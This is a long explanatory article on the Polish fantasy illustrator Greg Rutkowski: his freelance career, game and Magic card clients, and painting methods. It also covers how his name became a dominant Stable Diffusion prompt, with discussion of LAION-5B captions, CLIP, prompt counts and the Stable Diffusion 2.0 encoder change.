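# Greg Rutkowski: career, painting style and part in the AI art debate

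## Early work and the move to full-time freelancing

Greg Rutkowski (Grzegorz in Polish) is a Polish illustrator and concept artist who paints dragons, wizards and wide landscapes, mostly for fantasy games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Many people who have never played either game know his name because in 2022 it became one of the most common style instructions in AI image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions called prompts. By mid-September 2022, his name had appeared in about 93,000 prompts on Lexica, a website that tracks pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to the MIT Technology Review article *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). The art publication Hyperallergic also covered the story, in *He’s Bigger Than Picasso on AI Platforms, and He Hates It*. By then Rutkowski had been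 living off commissions for about thirteen years.

### The trade he entered

Rutkowski has done illustration, concept art and key art. An illustration is a finished picture for the public to see, such as one in a rulebook, on a playing card or on a magazine cover. Artists make concept art during production to settle how a game's or film's places, creatures and characters will look, and the public may never see it. Key art is the main promotional picture for a game or an expansion, and Rutkowski has made key art for the online role-playing game Neverwinter.

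Rutkowski described concept art in Lightspeed's *Artist Spotlight*, an early interview with the science fiction and fantasy magazine. The artist turns a written description into an image of a character or a location. Other people then build the next step from that image, and at the end the artist can find his own contribution somewhere in the finished product. This process was his favorite part of the job.

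The labels "illustration" and "concept art" overlap in practice. Lightspeed put Rutkowski's picture "The Day We Left Earth" on its cover, which would ordinarily make it an illustration, but he had used it for a tutorial on concept art and the interviewer discussed it as concept art. Most people in the trade seem to do both kinds of work. In a Polish survey of digital artists, *Rola sztucznej inteligencji w pracy grafika cyfrowego* ("The role of artificial intelligence in the work of the digital artist"), 90% of respondents said they did illustration and 70% said they did concept art, so at least 60% must do both.

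Rutkowski usually paints digitally. Digital painters work on a computer, usually with a pressure-sensitive pen, a tablet and software such as Photoshop. Pressing harder on the tablet can make a stroke thicker or denser, roughly as with a brush. The software also lets a painter keep parts of a picture on separate layers, so they can repaint the sky on one layer without changing the castle on another.

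Another illustrator interviewed by Lightspeed disliked the tablet at first, kept using a mouse, and needed a few weeks to get used to the pen before using it on projects. The illustrator found that people with traditional training naturally paint on a single layer and add more only when a project requires them. The computer eventually replaced almost all of the illustrator's traditional work because it was fast and every step could be changed. Rutkowski, however, told Lightspeed that he sometimes still had to begin with pencil and paper.

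Freelancers have no employer to assign them work, so they use online portfolios to help art directors find them. Artists upload their portfolios to ArtStation, a website made for this purpose. DeviantArt, an older site, is both a gallery and a social network, with comments, followers and daily features. An art director who needs a dragon can look through many painters' dragons in an afternoon and write to one of them.

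Blogs and magazines also widened his audience. *The Fantasy Art of Grzegorz Rutkowski*, published on This is Cool, reposted a selection of his dark fantasy pictures with his permission and directed readers to his DeviantArt account, 88grzes. The games site Kotaku had a regular column on the work of video game artists. Kotaku Australia's entry on Rutkowski contained little more than a sentence about him and links to his website and ArtStation page.

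The portfolio also brings in some money directly. According to the art blog Lines and Colors, he sold painting tutorials and Photoshop brushes through Gumroad, a site for selling digital files, and prints through DeviantArt and the poster company Displate. In his printed interviews, he has not said how much of his income came from these sales rather than from commissions, or linked any particular commission to a client who came across his gallery. The account above therefore describes how the trade generally works, and applies to him only by inference.

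Freelancing is normal for an illustrator. Few of the artists in the Polish survey held salaried jobs in creative firms, and 23.3% were self-employed. The sample leans towards young illustrators who work for themselves or are just starting out, so it reflects Rutkowski's position around 2009 fairly well, though it is a poor guide to the trade as a whole.

### From a full-time job to commissions

Rutkowski was interested in art from childhood. According to Photoshop Tutorials' undated *Interview with Illustrator Grzegorz Rutkowski*, he drew comics and made illustrations inspired by cartoons, films and other comics. At 18 he planned to become a traditional painter, but he made his career with digital work. He mentioned this plan only in 2022, when he told the interviewer for Displate's *On the spot* that he had returned to it and that working in oils or acrylics was now his main goal.

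Rutkowski had two other passions, the guitar and skateboarding. He kept playing the guitar but gave up skateboarding when he began to paint seriously, because he now relied on his hands for work.

Rutkowski told Displate that he found it hard to say exactly how his career began, but he remembered getting his first serious commission in 2009, which allowed him to quit his full-time job and freelance full time. There is little else on the subject, and he did not say who the client was, what he painted, what job he left, or whether he had savings or other commissions lined up. The date relies on his memory thirteen years later. Photoshop Tutorials gave his time in the industry as about six or seven years, but its interview is undated, so this figure cannot confirm the year he started.

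Where he learned to paint is harder to establish. His long podcast interviews are the most likely places to find an answer. Learn Squared's *Episode 24*, from the online art school where he teaches a course, covers how he started and how he arrived at a traditional-looking way of painting in Photoshop. Tisch Academy, another art-teaching venture, describes its interview as running from his early inspirations to his later career. In *Art, Death & Robots*, the painter and teacher Ken Goshen talked with him for over an hour, mainly about AI. The published summaries of these episodes don't mention an art school, a degree or a teacher, and neither do his printed interviews.

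No reliable written source names an art school that Rutkowski attended, and none rules one out. Many digital artists are self-taught, including the illustrator loish, but Rutkowski has not said in print that he is. The closest he comes is in an interview with a DeviantArt writer, where he advises other artists that people differ, that no single solution suits everyone and that nobody gets better at drawing without practice. An artist with formal training could give the same advice, so it doesn't show that he taught himself.

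Rutkowski told Displate that his two biggest early influences were J. R. R. Tolkien, who wrote *The Lord of the Rings*, and Peter Jackson, who directed the films of it. He credited Tolkien for content and Jackson for the image and cinematography. He told Lightspeed that he had been interested in cinematography for the past two years and called it his unfulfilled dream, and he told Photoshop Tutorials that he wanted a picture to feel like a screenshot from a film. In 2022, Jackson was still the first person he named when Displate asked whom he would like to work with.

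Rutkowski mostly admired living painters in his own line of work. He named Michael Kutsche, Craig Mullins, Andrée Wallin, Sławomir Maniak and Marek Okoń to Lightspeed. By 2022 he was naming Piotr Jabłoński, Jamie Jones, Craig Mullins and Sergey Kolesov, "and many more". Only Mullins, an American pioneer of digital painting, appears on both lists.

### Early pictures

Rutkowski's early work was dark in subject and tone. Lightspeed's interviewer noticed that his gallery was full of character portraits and strong contrasts between light and shadow, and asked whether the contrasts were deliberate. Rutkowski answered that he was still looking for the right way to show what he wanted. He said he used hard contrast because he felt comfortable with it and because, as a fantasy fan, he leaned toward the dark side of the genre.

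He also said that the choice between a portrait and a landscape depends on how close the viewer should be to the story. Both are meant to create an atmosphere, he said, but a portrait brings the viewer close enough to read the character's face and share the feeling, while a wide scene keeps the viewer at a distance.

Rutkowski told Photoshop Tutorials that his pictures carried no message or symbols, at least for now, and that he concentrated on mood and left viewers to interpret the story. Some of his followers wrote short tales about his pictures, which he considered the goal.

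The pictures he discussed in that interview included "Cu Chulainn", which shares its name with a hero of Irish legend, and "Runo the Power of Thunder". He made a quick sketch for "Cu Chulainn", which "went through", and then tried to give it a particular mood, drawing mostly on Moria, the underground dwarf city in *The Lord of the Rings*. He remembered very little about "Runo". He said he could not recall how many revisions it had taken, and guessed from this that it had been fairly straightforward.

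Both pictures were probably commissions, because somebody has to approve a sketch for it to go through, and revisions usually come at a client's request. Rutkowski did not say who commissioned them, but the titles offer a clue. The interviewer called the pictures "Cu Chulainn advanced" and "Runo the Power of Thunder advanced". Another artist, BillCreative (2017), also subtitled a card picture, *Dragon Princess Saggan*, "Advanced" and stated that it was for Legend of the Cryptids, a mobile card game from Applibot. The company bought art from a great many freelancers, and Kotaku joked that every other artist on the planet had recently painted cards for the game.

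That makes Legend of the Cryptids a reasonable guess for both of Rutkowski's pictures, but "Advanced" is a common word, and other card games could have graded their cards in the same way. The 2017 card is also by a different artist, so it doesn't show who paid Rutkowski. Without a statement from him or a credit from the publisher, the client remains unidentified.

Rutkowski seems to have painted "Dragon's Breath" for himself rather than for a client. It shows a dragon breathing a column of flame onto a single rider and horse in an empty field. DeviantArt featured it on 19 February 2016 as a Daily Deviation, the site's daily pick of members' work, and lovelessdevotions then interviewed him for *Decoding Daily Deviations* about how he made it. He said that artists concentrate on detail, rendering and proper composition in commercial pieces, but can experiment with the fundamentals in pictures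 they make for themselves. He did not explicitly say that "Dragon's Breath" was uncommissioned, but the contrast makes little sense otherwise.

He began the picture in 2012 as a quick sketch to get the idea down. The sketch already had the subject and most of the composition, though the view was at first slightly oblique. He worried that the picture might be too obvious and too simple, and thought about adding more characters and making the surroundings more complex. Instead, he stripped the setting down to a raw, empty field, "like a desolation".

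He wanted a large space and wanted the viewer to grasp how big the dragon was. An empty field helps with both, since it leaves only the horse and rider to compare with the dragon, whereas a village or a crowd would have distracted the viewer. The one elaborate element he insisted on keeping was the pair of wings wrapped in cloud and smoke, which he thought would catch the eye. In the finished picture they frame the scene from above and, as lovelessdevotions observed, lead the viewer's gaze down to the fire. He kept the lighting just as plain, using only the dragon's flame and some ambient light.

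This account comes from a single interview on DeviantArt. Photoshop Tutorials printed an answer about the same picture, but it matches the DeviantArt one word for word, so it is not a separate recollection. Asked what he would do differently, Rutkowski said he would like to change many things, and picked out the dragon's neck, which he thought looked flat. He was pleased with the feature and said he still considered DeviantArt his main gallery after all these years.

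Rutkowski spent 10 to 12 hours on "Dragon's Breath" in Photoshop CS5. According to Creative Bloq, he later spent 20 to 40 hours on a Dungeons & Dragons illustration or a piece of key art. The increase fits his remark about where the effort goes in commercial work.

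## Commissions for games and the look of the paintings

### Clients and credits

Rutkowski's clients become easier to trace once he starts working on video games, because studios publish the names of the people who made them. MobyGames' *Grzegorz Rutkowski*, a page in a database that takes corrections from the public, lists three such credits. Linnemann's *Magic's Newest Artists* (2017) names his first cards for the card game Magic: The Gathering, and The Casual Planeswalker's *Cards Illustrated by Grzegorz Rutkowski* sorts his cards by set. He discussed his work on the online game Neverwinter in Creative Bloq's *Neverwinter exclusive*. The names of his other clients come from articles about AI that mention them in passing, such as Creative Bloq's *It's terrifying* and PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off more than Picasso*.

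| Year | Client or product | What he made | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Deadfall Adventures | Concept art | MobyGames |
| 2015 | The Witcher 3: Wild Hunt | Promotional art | MobyGames |
| From 2017 | Magic: The Gathering | Card illustrations | Linnemann; The Casual Planeswalker |
| 2019 | Anno 1800 | Illustrations, as lead illustrator | MobyGames |
| 2022 | Horizon Forbidden West | Possibly key art | Press only; no credit found |
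| 2022 | Neverwinter: "Dragonslayer" | Key art | His interview with Creative Bloq |
| 2022 | Neverwinter: "Northdark Reaches" | Key art | His interview with Creative Bloq |
| 2023 | Neverwinter: "Menzoberranzan" | Key art | Creative Bloq |
| Undated | Dungeons & Dragons | Illustrations | His interview with Creative Bloq |
| Undated | Disney, Blizzard, Games Workshop | Unknown | PC Gamer only; unconfirmed |

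The first two games, The Farm 51's Deadfall Adventures and CD Projekt Red's The Witcher 3, came from Polish studios. Rutkowski was one of the concept artists on Deadfall Adventures. His credit on The Witcher 3 is for "promotional art", which could mean anything from a poster to a magazine cover. The credit doesn't identify a particular picture, but it confirms that he worked on the game, which Kotaku Australia also named.

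Wizards of the Coast publishes both Magic and Dungeons & Dragons. It releases new sets of Magic cards several times a year, and each card has a small illustration. In 2017, Linnemann, who writes about the game's art, listed fifteen names of cards illustrated by Rutkowski, including "The Locust God", "The Scarab God" and "Torment of Hailfire". The Casual Planeswalker has 26 entries for him, but "Khalni Ambush" appears twice, so they cover 25 different cards. Only four names are on both lists: "Dune Beetle", "Lord of the Accursed", "Torment of Hailfire" and a Horror token (a marker that represents a creature during play).

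Both lists can be correct despite differing so much, because Wizards of the Coast often reprints cards in later sets, sometimes with new art by a different artist, and a database may show only one version. Reprints also make the set shown a poor guide to when Rutkowski painted a card. The Casual Planeswalker lists "Lord of the Accursed" under a 2021 product, although Linnemann listed it in 2017. The four cards on both lists are the most reliable evidence of his start in the game.

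His later cards include "Wizard's Lightning" and "Sarkhan, Fireblood" (2018), "God-Eternal Oketra" (2019), "Kazandu Mammoth" and "Mind Drain" (2020), and "Harald, King of Skemfar" (2021). He is known for dragons, but his subjects for Wizards of the Coast have included a beetle, a mammoth and an elf king.

Anno 1800, a Ubisoft city-building game about nineteenth-century industry and trade, was further from his usual subjects. Press lists generally give only the series name, "Anno", but MobyGames credits him as lead illustrator on Anno 1800, the most senior role among his three credits there.

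Rutkowski's work on Horizon Forbidden West, an action game that Sony published in February 2022, is less certain. Hyperallergic listed it among his clients, and Creative Bloq used it as an example of the key art he paints. However, he has no credit for it on MobyGames and is not among the eleven artists and two studios named in Creative Uncut's *Horizon Forbidden West Art*. The game's "Story Key Art" is by another artist, telpenar (*Horizon Forbidden West*). Rutkowski may well have painted a different promotional picture, since a game of that size needs more than one and Creative Bloq's writer had spoken to him, but no credit or named picture confirms it.

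His work on Neverwinter, a free online role-playing game from Cryptic Studios set in the world of Dungeons & Dragons, is much better documented. The expansion "Dragonslayer", released on 16 June 2022, mainly added hunts in which players enter dragons' lairs and fight them (Fredrickson, 2022, *The dragon hunts have begun in Neverwinter*). "Northdark Reaches" followed on 8 November. According to Xbox Wire's *Neverwinter* (2022), the novelist R. A. Salvatore and his son Geno helped develop its story, about the search for a missing scout. Epic Games Store's *Explore the city of Menzoberranzan in Neverwinter’s newest module!* (2023) announced another expansion on 28 March 2023, which opened Menzoberranzan, a city of the dark elves known as drow, to players for the first time.

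Rutkowski probably started working on Neverwinter in 2022 or shortly before. In a Creative Bloq article celebrating the game's tenth anniversary, he described "Dragonslayer" as his first key art for the game and "an introduction into a whole new world". That picture accompanied an expansion released nine years after the game's launch. The article says he had worked on the game since its launch, but this seems to have overstated how long he had been involved.

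Rutkowski paints for Dungeons & Dragons itself, and he discussed the work with Creative Bloq. The article doesn't name any rulebook or adventure, so the individual pictures are hard to date.

PC Gamer mentions Disney, Blizzard and Games Workshop as Rutkowski's clients but gives no product or year. None of the three appears in his MobyGames credits. That is slight evidence against work for Blizzard, which makes video games, but almost none against work for Games Workshop, whose main business is tabletop miniatures, or Disney, which could have hired him for something other than a game. Freelancers also often go uncredited. He may have worked for all three, but a passing mention in a news article is weak evidence that he did.

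### From the brief to the finished picture

The Neverwinter job began with an email from Alec Obert, the associate art director at Gearbox Publishing in San Francisco. Rutkowski already knew the game's world and accepted immediately. On a commission like this, the art director gives the artist a brief describing what the picture has to contain, then comments on the work as it develops.

Lucas Slominski, who makes key art for a similar game, *The Elder Scrolls Online*, has explained what goes into a brief. In his conference talk *Illustrating Tamriel* (Slominski, 2019), he introduced himself as a senior concept artist whose main responsibility was key art. In UESP's *ESO* (2017), an interview on a fan-run wiki, he described planning a picture of the Warden, a new type of character. He first discussed with the art director which elements to feature. They chose a fight to show off the Warden's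 special abilities, and they wanted a recognizable place from Morrowind, the new region, because the character and the region would come out together.

What the publisher has to sell therefore determines much of a key art picture. Slominski worked in-house and Rutkowski is a freelancer, but the Neverwinter expansions must have raised the same questions. An expansion about hunting dragons needs a dragon in its main picture. Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that key art should capture "some of the most important qualities of the game", which leaves the artist to decide how the required elements fit together.

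Rutkowski plans his paintings in rough sketches, often in black and white. Leaving out color lets him concentrate on value, or how light or dark each part of the picture is. A pale figure that stands out against a dark wall in the sketch will probably still stand out in color, but if the figure blends into the wall, giving it a brighter cloak may not be enough to make it visible.

Learn Squared's *Planning the Illustration*, the outline of Rutkowski's online course, breaks this stage into exercises. Students write themselves a brief and collect at least five reference pictures for every category in it. They then make four small, rough sketches on one canvas, pick the best and redraw it at full size, adding any details that will help them later. Students choose the sketch alone, but in commercial work the client usually has a say, as when the client approved his sketch for "Cu Chulainn".

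Rutkowski works out most of a picture in the sketch. He told Photoshop Tutorials that 80 to 90% of the composition of "Dragon's Breath" was there from the beginning. Getting approval at the sketch stage makes sense because moving a dragon takes minutes then and could take days in a finished painting.

Rutkowski works on color and lighting next. He told Creative Bloq that he has to think about both together because light also builds "the form and structure" of characters and creatures. A painter makes a dragon's neck look round by shading it gradually from the lit side into shadow. When Rutkowski complained that the neck in "Dragon's Breath" looked flat, he was describing a problem at this stage. Once the lighting works, he said, the rest of the process is more about the overall look.

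Rutkowski was stuck for quite a while on the early stage of "Northdark Reaches", looking for a good balance, although he liked the result and said the Neverwinter team loved it. "Keeping everything in balance is the most challenging part of creation," he said, referring to light, color, value, composition, the landscape and the importance of each character. A change to any of them can upset the others. If he brightens the sky behind a hero, for instance, the sky may draw more attention than the hero. Years earlier he had told Photoshop Tutorials that he struggled with some aspect of every commission, sometimes the sketch and sometimes the color.

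Rutkowski spends 20 to 40 hours, or two and a half to five eight-hour days, on a Dungeons & Dragons illustration or a piece of key art. Creative Bloq does not break the figure down, so it may not include finding references, waiting for comments and making revisions. A commission probably takes longer from the first email to the final file.

Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that he felt lucky to work on Dungeons & Dragons and Magic because he dealt directly with art directors who "appreciate a human hand". The finished Dungeons & Dragons pictures carry the artist's signature, and some fans collect the originals and follow the artists' careers.

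### Composition, light and influences

MIT Technology Review chose "Castle Defense" (2018) as an example of Rutkowski's painting, but he has said more about how he made "Dragon's Breath" and the Neverwinter pictures. Those works are more useful for understanding his style because readers can compare his stated aims with the results.

In "Dragon's Breath", the empty field shows how big the dragon is. The flame is the brightest part of the picture and connects the dragon to its victim, so a viewer can follow the action by looking from the fire to the figures at either end.

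Painters use a hard edge, where one shape stops sharply against another, to attract attention, and a soft edge, where two shapes blend, to let an area recede. The cloud and smoke around the dragon's wings break up their outline, which makes the wings look larger because the viewer can't see exactly where they end. The painter also doesn't have to paint every fold of skin, detail that would draw attention away from the fire.

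The key art for "Menzoberranzan" shows a group of elves hiding in a castle corridor. A corridor has no wide horizon to set a tiny figure against, and a group makes it harder to decide who should stand out. Rutkowski includes the "importance of each character" in his list of difficulties. He can make one elf more prominent with a brighter light, a clearer outline or a position nearer the viewer, but the others still have to look as if they belong in the scene.

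According to Creative Bloq, Neverwinter gave Rutkowski a passion for larger paintings with several characters, and he planned to make more because they let him tell stories "in a much more vivid and convincing way". In his early interview with Lightspeed, he had treated close portraits and wide scenes as separate choices, each with its own advantages. A large group painting can combine them, showing faces clearly along with enough of the setting to explain what is happening.

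Landscape also remained important to him. Displate illustrated its interview with pictures called "Harbor Sunrise", "Golden Fields" and "Before the Storm", whose titles all suggest a particular light or weather. Lines and Colors noted the landscapes in his portfolio, alongside leathery-skinned dragons.

People often call this style classical. On *Paint Like The Masters*, the sales page for Rutkowski's course, Learn Squared offers to teach students through the Old Masters, the leading European painters from roughly the fifteenth to the eighteenth century. The slogan is "Rembrandt, Raphael, Rutkowski." Rembrandt is a reasonable comparison for the lighting, since he often set a few brightly lit figures against deep shadow. Raphael's clear outlines and even light have much less in common with Rutkowski's images, such as a dragon half hidden in smoke.

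Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that for Neverwinter he drew inspiration from Frank Frazetta, Boris Vallejo, Simon Bisley, Tyler Jacobson and Jesper Ejsing. Frazetta and Vallejo both painted in oils and made their names with fantasy book covers in the second half of the twentieth century. Jacobson and Ejsing are contemporaries of his who have illustrated for Dungeons & Dragons and Magic. Some of what looks like the influence of old oil painting may therefore have reached him through paperback covers and game art. He could easily have studied both, and he hasn't said how much came from each.

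Two of the artists Rutkowski admires most, Craig Mullins and Piotr Jabłoński, are digital painters. Jabłoński began as a teenage graffiti artist in Białystok and later moved from physical materials to Photoshop, according to Illustration History's *Piotr Jabłoński*. He has made fantasy pictures for books, comics and games, including Dishonored 2. Rutkowski told Displate that he was "drooling" over new work by both men, but he did not say what he had learned from them. Mullins is well known for digital pictures with loose, visible strokes, so his influence on Rutkowski is plausible, though this is a guess based on the resemblance.

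### A traditional look in Photoshop

Linnemann summed up Rutkowski's approach in 2017 as "Oil painting techniques in digital". He connected the thick brushstrokes in the battle scenes to Rutkowski's *plein air* studies, painted outdoors from life. Outdoor light soon changes, so a painter has to put down the large shapes and colors quickly and has little time for detail. An artist who has practiced this can suggest a distant crowd of soldiers with a few broad marks.

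Linnemann illustrated the point with "The Locust God" and labeled it digital. A Magic picture is only about two inches by three on the card, so most of the brushwork is visible only in a larger reproduction. A picture made in Photoshop can look like an oil painting, but it leaves no canvas to sell. Linnemann also thought Rutkowski could earn a lot from Magic pictures in real oils, because the game's collectors pay high prices for them.

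Part of the effect comes from the software. A Photoshop brush is essentially a small stamp that the program repeats along the path of the pen. A soft, round stamp leaves a smooth, airbrushed mark, while a ragged one leaves streaks and gaps that let the colors underneath show through, much as bristles do when they drag paint across canvas. Other artists can buy Rutkowski's brushes to start with the same marks.

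Anyone using the brushes still has to decide where to put the marks. Rutkowski told Creative Bloq that digital software had "really stunned" him at the start of his career, but he came to see it as just another tool. He said the creative process happens in his head and "all the decisions are there".

His course, "Paint Like The Masters", reflects this view. It uses Photoshop and has four lessons, with 69 videos lasting 7 hours and 38 minutes. Learn Squared sells it for $74 and recommends it for all skill levels. The first two lessons, on planning and color, take up more than half the time, at 4 hours and 18 minutes. The planning lesson includes some of his favorite Photoshop techniques, but most of the subjects in both would be just as useful to someone painting with a real brush.

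In the color lesson, students study value, shape, mood and light before they block in the colors, or roughly cover the main areas before refining any of them. The third lesson, the shortest at 1 hour and 10 minutes, covers surfaces and how light falls on them, and Learn Squared tells students to remove anything that doesn't serve the theme. Rutkowski had done the same with "Dragon's Breath" when he emptied the field.

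The final lesson lasts more than two hours and covers painting water, late additions and polishing. Students step back and look for places that need more definition or distract from the rest of the picture. They also consider post-processing, which means adjusting the whole image after the painting is done. An oil painter can change the overall tone of a finished canvas with a thin, transparent glaze, but a Photoshop user can undo the change.

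## How his name became a common prompt, 2022 and 2023

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, could imitate Rutkowski's painterly look in seconds when a user put his name in the prompt. Its developers had trained it on pictures from the web and the words attached to them, which included his name, rather than programming his style into it.

### From a caption to a picture

The pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of image links and captions released by the German nonprofit LAION. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), written on behalf of Rutkowski and nine other artists, uses LAION's paper to explain how the collection was built. LAION searched the code of web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive, for images with alt text, a written description that a website can attach to an image. It downloaded the images, used software to score how well each one matched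 its description, and dropped the poor matches. That left 5.85 billion web addresses with captions. The collection doesn't include the images themselves, so developers have to download them before they can train a model.

The checks on such collections are mostly automatic. According to *Glaze* (2023), a paper on protecting artists from imitation, collectors typically filter out only captions that are extremely short or incorrect. A caption with an artist's name would normally pass.

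An image generator can't use words directly, so its text encoder first turns them into numbers. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million images and their descriptions. CLIP turns a caption or an image into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Training moves each image and its caption close together. After enough pictures of dogs with "dog" in the caption, the word lands near pictures of dogs. Likewise, if many captions with Rutkowski's name accompany misty fantasy scenes, his name lands near them.

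A second model makes the picture. During training, the developers add random noise to a picture and teach the model to remove it, using the numbers from the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. The numbers from the prompt influence each step, so adding a name makes the picture more like the ones that usually accompanied that name in training.

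Adding an artist's name to a prompt can change the subject of the picture as well as the brushwork. In November 2023, the lawyers gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "chef" and then added artists' names to it. Adding the name of Gerald Brom, a painter of dark fantasy, produced gothic-looking chefs, one of them serving a shrunken skull. Adding the name of the photographer Jingna Zhang produced photographs of Asian people, like many of her own pictures. The lawyers argued that any difference had to come from the name. That is slightly too strong, because a generator normally produces a different picture each time, but chance probably doesn't explain the skull.

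Joseph Saveri Law Firm also cited an experiment by Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues, who prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for artwork from each of 70 artists. A CLIP model then matched 81% of the pictures to the right name. However, Stable Diffusion also relied on CLIP, so the two models may have associated each name with similar visual features. People who know the artists' work might have matched fewer of the pictures correctly.

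The best-known test with Rutkowski's name is in *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it*. The prompt described a wizard with a sword and "a glowing orb of magic fire" fighting a fierce dragon, and ended with "Greg Rutkowski". It didn't include "by" or "in the style of", or ask for a painting. The published results looked roughly like his work from a distance, but the details were wrong up close. One wizard had hair but no head, and spikes instead of arms, and another held something that looked part sword, part pterodactyl.

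The article did not include a picture made from the same prompt without his name. Most pictures of wizards fighting dragons are fantasy paintings, so some of the resemblance would probably have appeared without it. The test shows that Stable Diffusion could produce a picture similar to Rutkowski's work, but it does not show how much his name contributed to the similarity.

### Why his name in particular

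Some of his popularity came from an earlier image generator, Disco Diffusion, which offered his name in an example prompt. A version on the model-hosting site Replicate, *nightmareai/disco-diffusion*, still has that prompt as its default. It describes a painting of a lighthouse above "a tumultuous sea of blood by greg rutkowski and thomas kinkade". (Kinkade was an American painter of glowing cottages.) Anyone who ran the program without changing the prompt was using Rutkowski's name, even if they had never heard of him.

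The prompt ends with "Trending on artstation", another phrase that spread by copying. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) noted in *No Longer Trending on Artstation* that early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended such phrases, and that users then needed them to get good pictures. Many people probably used Rutkowski's name for the same reason. He told Creative Bloq that his popularity was "still a mystery" to him, but that he had become "like a meme" because using his name produced "cool results".

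MIT Technology Review also pointed to the supply of his pictures. Rutkowski is prolific, and many of his pictures are online in good quality. Many reached the training data from ArtStation. He had also added English alt text, which made the pictures easy to collect and match with prompts.

Exhibit A to the complaint lists eight of his pictures in LAION-5B, with their captions and web addresses, which readers can use to check this explanation.

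| Caption in LAION-5B | Where the image file was |
|---|---|
| "Dragon's Breath by Grzegorz Rutkowski" | Pinterest |
| "Grzegorz rutkowski dwarf 2 4" | ArtStation |
| "Oil Brushes for photoshop - Grzegorz Rutkowski" | YouTube |
| "Grzegorz rutkowski swamp ambush over 2 1400" | ArtStation |
| "1266-battle-of-dragon-cavern-grzegorz-rutkowski" | A site hosted by Squarespace |
| "Fisherman's boy by 88grzes" | DeviantArt |
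| "Archangel by 88grzes" | DeviantArt |
| "Underwater by 88grzes" | DeviantArt |

Only two of the eight came from ArtStation, and both were small square previews. Three came from DeviantArt. "Dragon's Breath" came from Pinterest, where users collect pictures from other sites. Andy Baio, a technologist, examined 12 million of Stable Diffusion's training images and likewise traced a large share to third-party sites such as Pinterest. The captions of the eight are titles and file names rather than careful descriptions for people who use screen readers.

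The eight pictures can't disprove the explanation, because the lawyers presented them as a sample. The artists found their pictures by searching for their own names on two websites, neither of which guarantees complete results. Those searches may have missed his carefully described pictures.

The total number of his pictures in LAION-5B is therefore unknown, but was probably much higher than eight. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that Stable Diffusion 1.1 needed 112 training images by a classical artist before it started to imitate that artist recognizably. Rutkowski is a living digital painter, so the number may be different for him, though it would be surprising if eight were enough.

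A picture's inclusion in LAION-5B also doesn't prove that a particular version of Stable Diffusion was trained on it. MIT Technology Review put the number of training images at 600 million, about a tenth of the collection.

None of the eight captions contains "Greg", the name people typed. This may be because Rutkowski looked himself up as "Grzegorz" in the artists' searches. OpenAI's encoder had learned from a separate, unpublished set of captions, where "Greg Rutkowski" may have been common.

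### What the counts measure

Lexica's index held more than 10 million images and prompts, so the 93,000 uses of his name appeared in less than 1% of it. His name was still far more common than those of Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci, which had about 2,000 uses each or fewer. A search of the site for "cat", reported in The Hustle's *AI can't get enough of this fantasy artist*, found only 16,800 images.

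A count like this can make use look more widespread than it was, since one prompt often produces several pictures. McCormack and colleagues analyzed DiffusionDB, a public set of 14 million Stable Diffusion images made from 1.8 million different prompts, or nearly eight images per prompt. If Lexica counted images and had the same ratio, 93,000 results would represent about 12,000 different prompts. A few users were also extremely active, and one entered 5,630 prompts in two weeks. These problems affect the count for Picasso too, so the comparison between the two artists is more reliable than either total.

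The count also misses many prompts, because people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers without any website recording what they typed. It doesn't show whether the pictures resembled his work, or whether anyone published or sold them.

In the best independent check, McCormack and colleagues found that Rutkowski's name appeared in 9.58% of the DiffusionDB prompts that named anyone. The illustrator James Jean came second with 1.43%, and Picasso was not in the top ten. These percentages exclude prompts without names, so Rutkowski's isn't directly comparable with his share on Lexica, but he was far ahead in both.

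His lead was much less clear on Midjourney, a rival image generator. MIT Technology Review found thousands of uses of his name there, but he didn't make McCormack and colleagues' top ten for Midjourney in 2022, where tenth place took only 0.80%. Craig Mullins, one of the painters Rutkowski most admires, came first. Rutkowski was also missing from the late 2023 list, which the film director Wes Anderson led with 0.51%. By then Midjourney had many more users, with broader tastes.

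However, a later count by the software company Kapwing placed Rutkowski second among illustrators, according to Creative Bloq's *New figures show which artists are most ripped off using Midjourney*. He came behind the Chinese artist WLOP, who had 166,415 uses, and ahead of Leonardo, who had 61,259. Kapwing searched about 4.9 million prompts for a prepared list of names and terms, so it could have missed popular artists who weren't on the list. McCormack and colleagues used software to find every name in their prompts, which is a better method for ranking artists, although their 2023 data covers only 16 days.

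The figure of 400,000 has much weaker support. In the BBC's *AI: Digital artist's work copied more times than Picasso*, Rutkowski said people had used his name in AI art tools more than 400,000 times since September 2022. The article names no index or method behind the number, though its picture caption states it as fact. The lawyers later called it an estimate and cited an article by the news site Decrypt. A total of several hundred thousand is plausible, given that Lexica had found 93,000 within weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, but no one can check Rutkowski's exact figure.

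### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 on 24 November 2022, and users soon noticed that Rutkowski's name no longer had the same effect in prompts. "What did you do to Greg," one asked, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Others complained on Reddit that the company had "nerfed" (weakened) the model. Many assumed that Stability AI had removed artists' pictures from the training data.

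Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, mentions no such removal. It describes training on a subset of LAION-5B chosen for attractive images and filtered to remove adult content. It also announces the replacement of OpenAI's text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION developed with Stability AI's support.

Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told The Verge (2022) that it had not removed artists' images from the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that the change came from how the tool encodes data, not from filtering out artists. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote in comments quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*.

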